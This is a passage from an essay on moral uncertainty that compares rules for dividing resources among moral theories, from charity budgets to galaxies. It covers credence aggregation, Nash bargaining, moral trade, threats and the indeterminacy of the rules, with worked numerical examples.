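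Averaging has the opposite weakness. It treats a credence of 0.9 as equally reliable whoever reports it, although people who claim to be nearly certain are often wrong. Here the average favours theory 1 only because one person is much more confident than the other two. That seems right if her confidence reflects years of study, but if it reflects her temperament, the head count is fairer and probably no less accurate.

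### What a survey of philosophers implies

A person who distrusts her own judgement could borrow the opinions of professional ethicists. The latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and about 100 questions, and Bourget and Chalmers (2023) analysed it in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. The table below gives the figures from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for the 1,741 who answered the question on ethical theory. The last two columns show the share each theory would get if respondents who chose none of the three were excluded.

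| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone | Share from first column | Share from second column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% | 37% | 38% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% | 32% | 30% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% | 31% | 32% |

Another 33.8% fall under "Other". This figure and the figures for people who accept only one theory add up to 100%, so "Other" must include those who accept more than one. The totals put that group at between about 11% and 17% of respondents. If "Other" were a party, it would be the largest, and a person using My Favourite Theory would have to follow a view with no content.

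With these weights no theory comes near a majority, so a parliament's decisions would depend almost entirely on deals and on how the delegates interpreted their theories. Each label covers a family of theories whose supporters can disagree about where to give money, and it is unclear how a virtue ethicist would spend 38% of a charity budget. Philosophers' answers about particular cases also fit the theories only loosely. About 31% of philosophers accept consequentialism at least in part, but only 22% would push a man off a bridge to save five people. Weights based on theories could therefore give pushing more support than philosophers do when asked directly.

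The question about food is easier to use. About 47% accept only the view that eating meat is permissible, while 40% accept only vegetarianism or only veganism. Someone who ignored all other answers and rescaled these shares into credences would think it 46% likely that eating meat is wrong. My Favourite Theory would permit her to eat meat. But a vegan dinner is permissible on all three views, so My Favourite Option and a rule that weighs the stakes would favour it unless her pleasure in meat counted for a great deal.

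The survey counts a philosopher who barely leans towards a view the same as one who is sure of it. Treating its percentages as credences also assumes that philosophical training makes people better at ethics, which nobody can check against known answers. According to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, most respondents came from North America, Europe and Australasia, so many probably share teachers and traditions. Bourget and Chalmers suggest a more modest use for such distributions, which philosophers often cite to justify taking a view seriously. For that purpose, a view only needs a substantial following, and the exact percentage matters little.

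### Inflating a share

If a group divides money by reported credences, its members have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose each of the three people in the example wants the whole $300 divided by her own credences. If the group averages their reports, the first can claim to be certain of theory 1, and the other two can each claim to be only 10% sure of it. The average is then 40%, which is what the other two want, instead of the 57% that honest reports would give. The first person can't raise it any further because she has already claimed certainty.

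Multiplicative pooling is even more vulnerable to exaggeration. If the first person claims 99.99% credence and the others answer honestly, theory 1 gets 94%, compared with 60% under averaging. If she claims to be certain, theory 1 gets everything, because multiplying by her zero credence in theory 2 reduces that theory's share to zero. Under the median, she has no reason to exaggerate, since reporting 1 instead of 0.9 leaves the middle value at 0.4. But the median ignores how strongly she believes in theory 1, and with three or more theories the medians may not add up to 100%.

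Splitting a theory into variants is harmless if people divide the same credence among the variants, except under rules that compare single theories, such as My Favourite Theory, or that give every representative equal bargaining weight. Duplicates do not affect Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Nash rule. But even under a sound rule, the list of theories can distort the result if it influences people's credences. People who fill in a form with four versions of utilitarianism and one of Kantianism may give utilitarianism more credence than they otherwise would, just as the savings of Lloyd's investors followed the mix of funds on offer.

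Under head counts, a view's share also grows whenever it gains followers, whether through argument, pressure or raising children in it. Suppose 60 people hold theory 1 and 40 hold theory 2, and the second group then raises 100 children who share its view. Support for theory 2 rises from 40% to 70%, although nobody has discovered anything about ethics. An average of people's credences would shift in much the same way. A person who uses her own credences can ask how a view won its followers and discount them accordingly. This is a strong reason to prefer her credences to popular support when the aim is to find out what is right.

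Her own credences can also be swayed. If she gives 30% of her money to a movement, she will probably meet its members and hear its arguments more often than its rivals', and its share may grow as a result.

### Those who have no say

Averages and head counts include only those who can answer. Future people can't report their credences yet, and animals presumably have no credences in moral theories. Their interests can still influence a decision if living people believe those interests matter. When PhilPapers asked philosophers which groups have some conscious members, 65% accepted or leaned towards including fish, 35% flies and 24% worms. Such opinions could help a person decide how much credence to give a theory that counts these animals, but the animals' share then depends entirely on human opinion.

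Barrett and Schmidt examine this problem through public justification, the principle that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. They think moral uncertainty supports the principle up to a point, because if a reasonable person objects to a law, there is a real chance that the law is wrong. Many plausible theories also hold that coercion needs a special justification, and none holds that failing to coerce is wrong in itself.

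The principle fails when people disagree about whether a group matters at all. A tax on meat might prevent enormous suffering, but some reasonable people think animals have no moral status and would reject it. The same can happen with laws that protect people in other countries or in the distant future. Barrett and Schmidt calculate that even someone with 5% credence that factory farming is wrong should regard it as disastrous in expectation, because it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. They conclude that public justification should carry great weight but be overridden when the stakes are high enough.

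That solution depends on multiplying credence by stakes, which Proportionality does not do. Leaving animals and future people out when setting the credences therefore does more harm under proportional shares, because their large numbers can't make up for a small share.

Widening the group raises the question of who else belongs in it. Barrett and Schmidt would give some weight to objections from outside a country, since outsiders may also be right, but more to objections from residents, who know local conditions better and are the ones the law coerces. They want the group of reasonable people to consist largely of those whose views have a decent chance of being right. This excludes absurd views, but whoever judges which views have a decent chance must rely on their own credences. Barrett and Schmidt also consider counting people as reasonable only if they are morally uncertain themselves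 and take stakes into account, but worry that this would leave mostly academic philosophers.

### Doubts about how to set credences

A person may be unsure whether to trust her own judgement or a survey, then unsure how to divide her trust between them, then unsure about that division, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same regress for decision rules, and their replies largely apply here. They point out that although people can doubt at any given level, this does not mean that anyone doubts at every level at once. They add that it is hard to understand what fourth-level uncertainty would be.

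MacAskill and colleagues sketch a rule for such cases, under which a person goes up the levels until she reaches a question she is not uncertain about and acts on that answer. A question she has never considered counts as one she is not uncertain about. The rule gives every actual person an answer, but the answer can depend on how much she happens to have thought about. Someone who has never heard of a survey of philosophers would use her own credences, while someone who has might not. MacAskill and colleagues also accept that every theory must eventually apply to people who doubt it. Even "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to a person who believes she should do something else. By the same reasoning, a rule that she should follow her evidence applies to her whether or not she accepts it.

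Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, replies with a mathematical argument that the hierarchy of doubts converges to a definite value for each option if assessments at every level are numbers of the right kind and meet some fairly weak conditions. The three people's credences can illustrate this informally. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the average, which gives theory 1 57%, and to the head count, which gives it 33%. She is also unsure how to combine these results. Averaging them gives 45.0%, and multiplicative pooling gives 44.7%, so the next doubt hardly matters.

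The method fails for someone who thinks some views can't be expressed in numbers. Its answer also depends on the weights she starts with. If she gave the average 80% of her trust instead of half, theory 1 would get about 52%. This is acceptable for one person, because any use of experts or surveys has to rest on her own trust in them. But a group whose members trust different methods has no single set of weights to start with.

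Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, finds a similar problem for AI designers when there is disagreement about which methods to use. Robinson argues that the existing ways of stopping the regress are too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new strategy. An organisation can also stop the regress by settling in advance who has the final say, as Open Philanthropy did in 2018 when it left the decision to Tuna and Moskovitz.

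## Sharing out the long-term future

A funder who divides this year's budget badly can divide next year's differently. But people may eventually have to share out the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies, and they may get only one attempt. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how good the future could be if people with different moral views each controlled part of it and could trade. The essay is the third in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series published by the research organisation Forethought about improving the futures in which humanity survives.

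Moorhouse and MacAskill think that advanced AI will very likely make the people who decide how to share out the long-term future millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. They also worry about early lock-in, where some event makes it impossible for later generations to bring about a very good future. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the series also argues that people will be able to act this century in ways that predictably affect the far future.

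Moral theories differ on how much such resources are worth. On a satiable theory, one galaxy of free, happy and varied societies might be close to the best possible future, and a second would add very little. Total utilitarianism is proportional, or "linear" in Forethought's terms, so the second galaxy adds as much as the first. This difference hardly matters when dividing a charity budget, because no donor has enough money to satiate any theory. It can matter more than the credences when dividing galaxies.

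### Dividing 100 galaxies

In an invented example, a person has 50% credence in each of two theories, one satiable and one proportional, and 100 galaxies to divide between their purposes. If x galaxies go to the satiable theory's purposes, the result scores x / (x + 0.01) on that theory, so a hundredth of a galaxy scores 50% and one galaxy scores 99%. The score on the proportional theory is the percentage of the galaxies that its representative controls.

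If the disagreement point is nothing for either side, the Nash rule maximises

x / (x + 0.01) × (100 − x)

This is largest when x = √1.0001 − 0.01, or about 0.99. The satiable theory's representative therefore gets about one galaxy and the other representative gets about 99. A second galaxy would raise the score on the satiable theory by 0.5% but lower the score on the proportional theory by 1%.

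Under the Moral Marketplace Theory, each representative starts with 50 galaxies, and they make no trades. The proportional theory's representative wants the other's 49 spare galaxies but has only galaxies to offer in exchange.

| Disagreement point | Galaxies for the satiable theory | Score on the satiable theory | Score on the proportional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either | 1 | 99% | 99% |
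| A fair lottery for all 100 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 galaxies each | 50 | 99.98% | 50% |

In the lottery row, the satiable theory's representative bargains from a very weak position, because a 50% chance of getting everything is worth no more on that theory than a hundredth of a galaxy for certain. Lloyd objected to this effect of the Nash rule. But protecting the satiable theory's share here means keeping 49 galaxies for a gain of less than one percentage point, when giving them to the other theory would nearly double the score on a theory that the person thinks is just as likely to be true.

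Credence has little effect on the division in the first row. The weighted Nash rule gives the satiable theory's representative about 3 galaxies if the person has 90% credence in that theory, and about a third of a galaxy if she has 10%. Proportionality would give it 90 and 10 galaxies respectively. At either credence, the Nash division scores at least 97% on both theories, so the extra galaxies under Proportionality seem to serve little purpose.

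The two sides may also trade away from an equal split. Suppose the satiable theory's 50 galaxies are far away, and there is a 1% chance that aliens already occupy all of them. The expected score on that theory is then 98.98%. A single galaxy that is certainly empty would score 99.01%, so the theory's representative would swap all 50 for it. Nash bargaining that starts from the equal split gives the satiable side about 7 safe galaxies and the other side everything else. Forethought expects real people to make similar trades, because those whose values have diminishing returns will prefer safe resources near Earth to a gamble on distant ones.

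### Moral trade

People with different views can make such deals without imaginary representatives. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the same cause, and each thinks the deal makes the world better.

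Ord plots each option as a point showing how choiceworthy it is on each party's view, and marks one option as the default, which is what happens if the two don't trade. He noted that moral uncertainty has no counterpart to this default, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later had to choose a disagreement point to fill that role. If real people divide the galaxies, the default is whatever each of them could do with the power they have, but if a person or institution divides the galaxies by credence, someone has to stipulate the default. The table shows how much the result depends on that choice.

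Sometimes no single option is better than the default for both parties. Ord gives the example of two people who could achieve more by working together on one project, although each would rather work alone on her own project than join the other's. If the chance recurs, they can take turns. If it doesn't, they can toss a coin, or one can compensate the other by redirecting some of her charitable donations. Compensation usually works better for both. It is also possible for other one-time decisions, since those who get less of one thing can have more of another.

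Moral trade also needs two kinds of trust. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, which Ord calls factual trust, and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which he calls counterfactual trust. Contracts and penalties can help with the first but not the second. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, with AI delegates searching for deals with almost no effort. That would largely solve the problem of factual trust, but it would help less with counterfactual trust. If people paid someone to leave distant galaxies to others, they would still have to guess whether she would otherwise have used them.

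### How much shares and trade could secure

Forethought's example of a successful trade has the same structure as the table's first row. Most people in a society hold common-sense views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the minority gets all the other galaxies that humanity can reach. The outcome is then close to the best possible by each group's standards. Forethought thinks this could happen even if one group were much smaller than the other.

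Trade is harder when several proportional theories compete. If shares follow credence and no one trades, a proportional theory with 10% credence gets 10% of what it could have. A person who divides everything among proportional theories this way can expect to achieve a fraction of the attainable value equal to the sum of the squared credences. With credences of 60% and 40%, that is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%, compared with 60% from giving everything to the more likely theory. The split guarantees some value whichever theory is true, but its expected value is modestly lower.

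One remedy is a "hybrid good", Forethought's term for something that uses the same resources to do well on two theories at once. Hedonists, who value only pleasure, and people who also value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. The table below uses invented numbers to show what this could add. A person has 10% credence in each of ten theories, five satiable and five proportional, and treats each theory's best possible future as 100%.

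| Arrangement | Each satiable theory | Each proportional theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten galaxies per theory | 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| One galaxy per satiable theory, 19 per proportional theory | 99% | 19% | 59% |
| The same, but the proportional side puts its 95 galaxies into a hybrid that is 40% as good as each theory's favourite use | 99% | 38% | 69% |

The hybrid does better than separate shares here because 40% is more than a fifth. With only two proportional theories, a hybrid would have to exceed one half, and even a perfect one could only double the result. Adding theories lowers this threshold but makes a suitable hybrid harder to find.

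*Convergence and Compromise* suggests that such hybrids will be hard to find for proportional views, because each view's best use of a galaxy is probably very specific. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, no single act serves both, and each would gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

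Versions of the same theory can also conflict. Two classical utilitarians may disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Someone might divide a 40% credence in utilitarianism equally among 40 precise versions, each of which implies that the best experiences according to the others are nearly worthless. Utilitarianism would still receive 40 galaxies, but they would produce only about 1% of the attainable value on whichever version is true.

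Some theories take little to satisfy. Moorhouse describes two in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 set of replies to readers. A person may want only her own corner of the universe to go well and nothing morally repugnant to happen elsewhere, or she may value things that others would give up little to provide. Moorhouse thinks such views are harder to defend than they first appear but "not totally doomed".

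In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5% to 10%. This personal judgement covers every route to a good future. Forethought considers trade and compromise the most likely route, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the value would come from trade.

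One reader asked Moorhouse why we shouldn't just try to improve society steadily if we will probably miss the best future. Moorhouse partly answered this by warning that measuring everything against the best possible future can make a very good one look worthless, even though it might be far better than anything humanity has known. That future may already be nearly perfect on a satiable theory, but on a proportional theory it still has only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

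### Theories that condemn what others do with their shares

So far each theory has valued only what its own representative does with its galaxies. Many real theories also count what happens in the galaxies that other representatives control. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a theory on which only preventing suffering matters. Filling a galaxy with people, most of them happy, scores 1 on total utilitarianism and −1 on the other theory. Settling the galaxy more carefully removes 90% of the suffering but lowers its total utilitarian score by 5%.

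| | Total utilitarianism | Suffering-focused theory |
|---|---|---|
| Each side controls 50 galaxies, and the suffering-focused side leaves its own empty | 50 | −50 |
| All 100 galaxies settled with care | 95 | −10 |

Both sides gain from the careful arrangement, and the Nash rule selects it. The suffering-focused side has no use for its galaxies, so it can trade them for safeguards everywhere.

The result is very different if the disagreement point is an empty universe, where both theories score 0. On the suffering-focused theory, any settlement that involves suffering is worse than that. The Nash rule would therefore keep the universe empty however little credence the person had in that theory, just as it forbade every drive that kills insects. The same disagreement point that sensibly gave the satiable theory one galaxy gives the suffering-focused theory a veto.

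Views about creating people divide in the same way. On some, adding happy people is neither good nor bad, so only people who already exist, or will exist anyway, matter. Such a theory is satiable, so its representative could give up almost all of its share. Anti-natalism is much harder to accommodate, because on that view every settled galaxy is bad, whatever safeguards protect the people in it. If each additional settled galaxy adds the same loss on anti-natalism, just as it adds the same gain on total utilitarianism, then each galaxy that changes hands helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other, and equal shares permanently leave 50 galaxies settled and 50 empty.

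Moorhouse's person who wants only her own corner and no atrocities elsewhere is easier to help. If she owns 50 galaxies and needs one, she can trade the other 49 for everyone else's promises not to commit atrocities. So ownership has an advantage that wasn't visible in the simple example. A satiable theory's representative would use the galaxies that looked wasted to protect people or animals in places it doesn't control.

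### Threats

The same concern for what happens elsewhere makes a theory vulnerable to threats. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for projects he thinks are worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. In an ordinary moral trade, neither party would think this about the other.

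The Nash rule rewards threats if they can change the disagreement point. Suppose Alice and Bob each own 50 galaxies, and each galaxy is worth 1 point to its owner. Alice commits to filling one of hers with suffering unless they reach a deal. Carrying out this threat would lose her 1 point and Bob 10, so the disagreement point moves from (50, 50) to (49, 40). Equal-weight Nash bargaining now transfers 4.5 galaxies from Bob to Alice, and she never has to carry out the threat. If she threatened to do this with five galaxies, she would gain 22.5.

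Threats that people do carry out could be far worse. In a footnote, *Convergence and Compromise* considers what would happen if such threats used up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, since 99 − 1 = 98. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing.

Some theories limit how much value good things can add and, separately, how much bad things can subtract. A future large enough to hold everything may reach both limits. If the limits are equally far from zero, that future is worth nothing overall. If only the good side has a limit, the future will probably be worse than nothing. Trade can therefore easily satisfy these satiable theories only if someone also prevents the worst acts elsewhere.

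Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail in his parliament. Someone who only imagines the delegates can do this by stipulating that the disagreement point is what each delegate would do with its share if nobody else could see or respond. Real groups would have to enforce such a rule. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that existing laws on extortion and blackmail don't exclude every threat that would destroy value, which suggests that it is hard to define which threats to forbid. The total utilitarian who settles galaxies despite some suffering makes no threat, but someone who expected payment for adding safeguards would have a reason to plan a settlement without them first.

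Ord noticed a milder form of this problem. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord thought such incentives could reduce the gains from moral trade but were unlikely to make trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering deals where the offers made things worse. Bob can't protect himself this way, because refusing to pay doesn't stop Alice from acting.

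### Unequal power

Resources will be divided by credence only if the people who control them choose to do so. If those people bargain on their own behalf instead, a theory's influence depends on how many of them hold it and how much they own. *Convergence and Compromise* treats concentration of power as a major obstacle because a small group is less likely to include anyone who holds the correct view. Under a credence rule, a single ruler who was 5% sure of a theory would give it 5% of the resources, but nobody could make the ruler follow the rule.

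Spreading power widely may not protect minorities. A majority could ban things it doesn't value but a minority values highly, as most rich countries criminalise the distribution of psychedelic drugs. If each group held a share of the resources, the minority could use its own as it liked. In a parliament that trades votes, it could at least offer something in return for toleration.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives another reason to spread power, which applies even to proportional values. A moral public good is something whose existence many people value for moral reasons, though few would pay for it alone. In the essay's example, total wealth is $100 trillion and people get steeply diminishing returns from ordinary comforts. Beyond those comforts, each person values a dollar spent on a private project, such as simulated copies of herself, 5 billion times as much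 as a dollar spent on something everyone values a little.

| Who controls the wealth | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who do | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If all 10 billion people agree to act together, each dollar that one of them gives up moves $10 billion to the shared good, twice what is needed to outweigh the private project. With fewer than 5 billion people, the agreement would not be worth making. Because the gain comes from the number of parties, a moral parliament with representatives for five theories could gain at most fivefold this way.

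Forethought is cautious about predicting people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes whatever the price of doing good, and coordination wouldn't change what they spend. With some other preferences, one very rich person would fund more of the shared good than many coordinated people would, because satisfying one person's private wants takes fewer resources than satisfying everyone's.

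Coordination is also hard because each person would prefer everyone else to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses, and a contract that needs only 90% tempts people not to sign in the hope that enough others will. With advanced technology, a person might even change her own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask her to contribute. Forethought therefore thinks that governments with the power to tax are currently the best way to fund such goods. But taxation brings back the danger of the majority imposing its preferences, because people would also have to pay for shared goods they consider worthless.

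### Fixing the shares early or keeping them open

Suppose both theories are proportional, and the person expects further study to make her 90% sure of one of them, but she doesn't know which. If she fixes equal shares now, she gets 50% of the attainable value whichever theory is true. If she waits and then divides the resources by credence, she can expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Waiting is better unless the delay wastes more than about 39% of the resources.

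There is far less reason to wait when one theory is satiable. Setting aside a galaxy for it immediately loses 1% of the value possible on the proportional theory, and few discoveries about ethics would make that a serious loss. *Convergence and Compromise* similarly recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to the views that are easiest to satisfy, but notes that the case depends on how one compares a satiable theory's modest best future with the vast one on a proportional theory. With a common unit, MEC would give the satiable theory nothing in the 100-galaxy example only if one galaxy mattered on the proportional theory at least 100 times as much as complete success mattered on the satiable one, which some total utilitarians would accept.

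The timing of a bargain also changes what people ask for. Most people today care mainly about goods with steeply diminishing returns, such as comfort and security, so they might happily trade distant galaxies for a guarantee of those goods. Once they are extremely rich, their only unmet wants will be ones whose satisfaction keeps rising in proportion to resources, perhaps for more copies of themselves or more monuments, and those will take far more resources to satisfy. An early bargain therefore leaves more for people who already care about the far future, but it also takes advantage of people who don't yet know what they will want.

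*Convergence and Compromise* gives another reason for an early agreement. People don't yet know which values they would hold after long reflection, so they might now accept a widely endorsed process for reflecting and agree to abide by its results. After reflecting, they would know whether the process favoured them and could refuse. This kind of agreement fixes the procedure early, but the shares can still change.

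Waiting may not bring agreement, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people reflecting on morality to walkers who start in the same place and set off in slightly different directions. In the simple random-walk model in their footnotes, the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. If reflection works that way, a whole society may never make the jump from 50% to 90% in the example, although one person could still become more confident.

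In the 2026 discussion, one commenter argued for pausing AI development now, partly to gain time to study moral questions before humanity loses its chances to improve the future. Another agreed that a pause could help but thought it might do ten times as much good later, when AI systems could assist with the work. Both assume that people will still be able to act on what they learn.

An imaginary early bargain is harder to defend than a real one. Ajeya Cotra suggested that longtermists, before they knew how large the universe was, would have traded away their influence in one the size of ours. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* mentions the same argument, that a total utilitarian should behave as if she had made such a deal, and accepts that she may reject it. A funder can use the idea to adjust part of one budget and change her mind the next year, but using it to assign galaxies permanently would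 hold people to a promise they never made, based on a guess about the probabilities at the beginning of time.

These considerations favour giving satiable theories their small shares soon and leaving the rest undecided for as long as waiting does little harm. But if a few people hold the undecided galaxies in trust, they may come to treat them as their own, and if nobody does, the first to arrive will take them. A theory with a large early share could also use it to raise billions of people who believe in it, and a later revision based on the number of believers would then confirm the original division.

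## One case under rival rules: are the answers determinate?

The number of galaxies each theory got depended heavily on the rule and on where the bargaining started. The rules also give different results for an ordinary charity budget, even if the donor knows her credences exactly and nobody disputes what each theory values.

Suppose a donor has 80% credence in theory 1 and 20% in theory 2, and can divide a fixed sum among three projects. Spending it all on project A is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. Spending it all on C is worth 0 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and spending it all on B is worth 0.7 on both. Each project's value is proportional to the money spent on it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used these scores to show when their Nash rule selects a compromise. The results below are new calculations from the rules' definitions, not published findings.

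| Rule | A | B | C | Score on theory 1 | Score on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| MEC with equal ranges or equal variances | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Proportionality without trade | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Nash rule, starting from the worst outcomes | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Moral Marketplace Theory | 52% | 48% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
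| Nash rule, starting from a lottery weighted by credence | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Maximin | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Project A can get everything, nothing or several amounts in between. The marketplace and both versions of the Nash rule all lead to a mixture of A and B, but in different proportions.

Requiring a deal that both representatives accept rules out some budgets. If A gets a share a of the budget and B gets the rest, the split scores 0.7 + 0.3a on theory 1 and 0.7 − 0.7a on theory 2. Without a deal, the 80:20 split between A and C scores 0.8 and 0.2. Theory 1's representative therefore accepts any a of at least 1/3, and theory 2's accepts any a up to 5/7. Any split that gives A between about 33% and 71% is at least as good on both theories as the proportional split or a lottery with an 80% chance of funding A and a 20% chance of funding C.

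Within that range, negotiation alone does not determine the split. If the donor has $100,000, neither side can reject a deal that gives A $33,000 or one that gives it $71,000. The choice affects theory 2's score more, which ranges from 0.20 to 0.47, while theory 1's ranges from 0.80 to 0.91.

A rule's answer can be indeterminate because the rule is incomplete, because it needs an input that nothing settles, or because nobody can do the calculation.

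### Unfinished rules

Newberry and Ord don't specify how their delegates bargain, which can decide the outcome if the donor can fund only one project. Theory 1 has 80 delegates and theory 2 has 20. Because the delegates believe a lottery will decide, they could accept any deal that leaves A with between 34 and 71 votes and gives B the rest. But the donor actually funds whichever project has the most votes, so a deal that leaves A with 49 votes sends everything to B, while one that leaves it with 51 sends everything to A. Both sides would prefer either deal to no deal, and the rules don't determine which one they choose.

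The Moral Marketplace Theory includes a formula for bargaining, but Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what to do when the money can't be divided. A has a 52% chance of getting it under the version with a real lottery and gets it for certain under the version without randomising. If B were worth 0.73 on both theories instead of 0.7, A's chance in the lottery would fall to 49%, and the version without randomising would fund B.

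Small differences in procedure can also turn one rule into another. Ecoffet and Lehman show that if the theories in their Nash voting system choose how to rescale their scores instead of casting votes directly, the result is, under certain assumptions, a form of variance voting. A proposal described only as having theories "vote strategically" could therefore mean either rule.

Writing more rules can remove this kind of indeterminacy. Newberry and Ord list several that are still needed, including rules for when to convene the parliament and when to repeal its earlier policies. But several complete versions may be equally faithful to the original idea, and choosing among them is a further decision.

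### Inputs that nothing fixes

The two Nash rows in the table use the same formula and credences. Changing the disagreement point, which the donor has to stipulate, raises A's share from 33% to 64%.

The marketplace's disagreement point follows from who owns the money, and its 52% result needs only three of the four axioms that Kaczmarek and colleagues list for the Nash solution, once we set aside deals that leave either side worse off. The remaining efficient deals lie on a straight line, because each dollar moved from B to A adds a constant amount on theory 1 and subtracts a constant amount on theory 2. Since changing a theory's units makes no difference, we can rescale the gains so that each side's run from 0 to 1. The two sides are then in identical positions, so by symmetry each gets half of its largest possible gain, which gives 52%, the midpoint between 33% and 71%. The fourth axiom,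 independence of irrelevant alternatives, is not needed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Lloyd's Position Maximin also select the midpoint, if equal amounts of money count equally.

Symmetry is the axiom a critic could reject. If the representatives' bargaining weights match the credences, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule, the result lies 80% of the way along the range instead of halfway, and A gets 64% of the budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that the choice between equal and credence-based weights is "unimportant for our purposes". That is true of their main examples of contracts, where the credences are equal, but in this case the choice moves 12% of the budget.

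Equal weights also make the answer depend on how the donor counts theories. A's share rises from 52% to 59% if she splits theory 1 into two identical versions with 40% credence each, and falls to 46% if she splits theory 2 instead.

The result of approval voting depends on the approval threshold. At 80%, the default in Rethink Priorities' software, every budget that satisfies theory 1 ties for first. These include giving everything to A, giving A only a third, and the wasteful 80:20 split with C. At 70%, the only budget that both theories approve gives everything to B.

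Even a project that nobody would fund can change the result. Suppose the donor's list also includes project D, worth −1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. Variance voting across the four projects then moves all the money from A to B. The Nash rule that starts from the worst outcomes also gives everything to B. The donor can avoid this by ignoring dominated options, which also worked for Abdullah's grants. This fix is unnecessary in the marketplace, since D doesn't change how the representatives would spend their own shares.

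Credences are not arbitrary in the same way, but few people know theirs to within five points. If the donor can't tell whether her credence in theory 1 is 75% or 85%, A could get anywhere from 40% to 64% of the budget under the marketplace, and from 17% to 50% under the Nash rule that starts from the worst outcomes. For her, settling the disagreement point would remove only part of the uncertainty. MEC with equal ranges gives A everything at any credence in that range, but gives B everything at a credence just below 70%. Its answer is therefore more stable for this donor, but much less stable for someone whose credence is close to 70%.

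### Verdicts that nobody can work out

The donor's case is easy to calculate because it has only two theories, three projects and one decision, but the answer may change if she bundles this decision with others. Suppose she will also face an unrelated yes-or-no decision on which the theories disagree. Getting the outcome a theory favors is worth 0.1 according to theory 1 and 1 according to theory 2. If the marketplace's representatives settle both decisions together, using lottery tickets for the yes-or-no decision because it can't be divided, theory 2's representative gives up its whole claim on the budget in return for control of that decision. A then gets 100% of the budget instead of 52%.

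She will face many other decisions, most of which she can't foresee, so she can't work out the result of bundling them all.

Here there may be a correct answer that the donor can only estimate, whereas there is none when no rule fixes the disagreement point. If she suspects that more is at stake for theory 2 in her future choices than in this budget, she has a reason to give A more than 52% now, provided she will concede to theory 2 later.

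### Whether the rival rules are more determinate

MEC gives a single answer in the table only because the donor has already put the theories on a common scale. Suppose a unit on theory 2 is worth r units on theory 1. The expected scores are then 0.8 for A, 0.56 + 0.14r for B and 0.2r for C. A wins if r is below about 1.7, B wins if r is between about 1.7 and 9.3, and C wins if r is higher. Giving the theories equal ranges sets r at 1, but someone who rejects that convention could justify sending all the money to any of the three projects.

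My Favourite Theory doesn't depend on r, but it does depend on how we count theories. If theory 1 is split into five slightly different versions with 16% credence each, theory 2 becomes the favourite at 20%, and everything goes to C. By comparison, bargaining from proportional shares gives A between 33% and 71% under any of these ways of choosing the deal, and never funds C.

So a defender of bargaining can fairly say that the alternatives also leave choices open, and that those choices matter more in this case. But this shows only that the other rules have the same problem. Someone who thinks theories share a real common scale can also say that r has a true value, even if it is hard to find. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make no such claim for the disagreement point, which they would choose by its results.

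If the donor chooses a disagreement point because it gives A about half, she can't then cite the rule as a reason to give A about half. The rule could still guide her in a new case, as long as she keeps the same kind of disagreement point.

Further requirements may narrow the choice of rules. Rethink Priorities proposes judging a method partly by how well it represents the decision-maker. By that test, bargaining suits an organisation better than a single person, since it is odd to model a belief that one person holds with 20% credence as acting independently of her other beliefs. So a foundation and a private donor with identical credences have reason to use different rules. Resistance to fanaticism is another possible requirement, but it doesn't identify a single rule, since *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proposes several methods that meet it.

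### Agreement between rules as a guide

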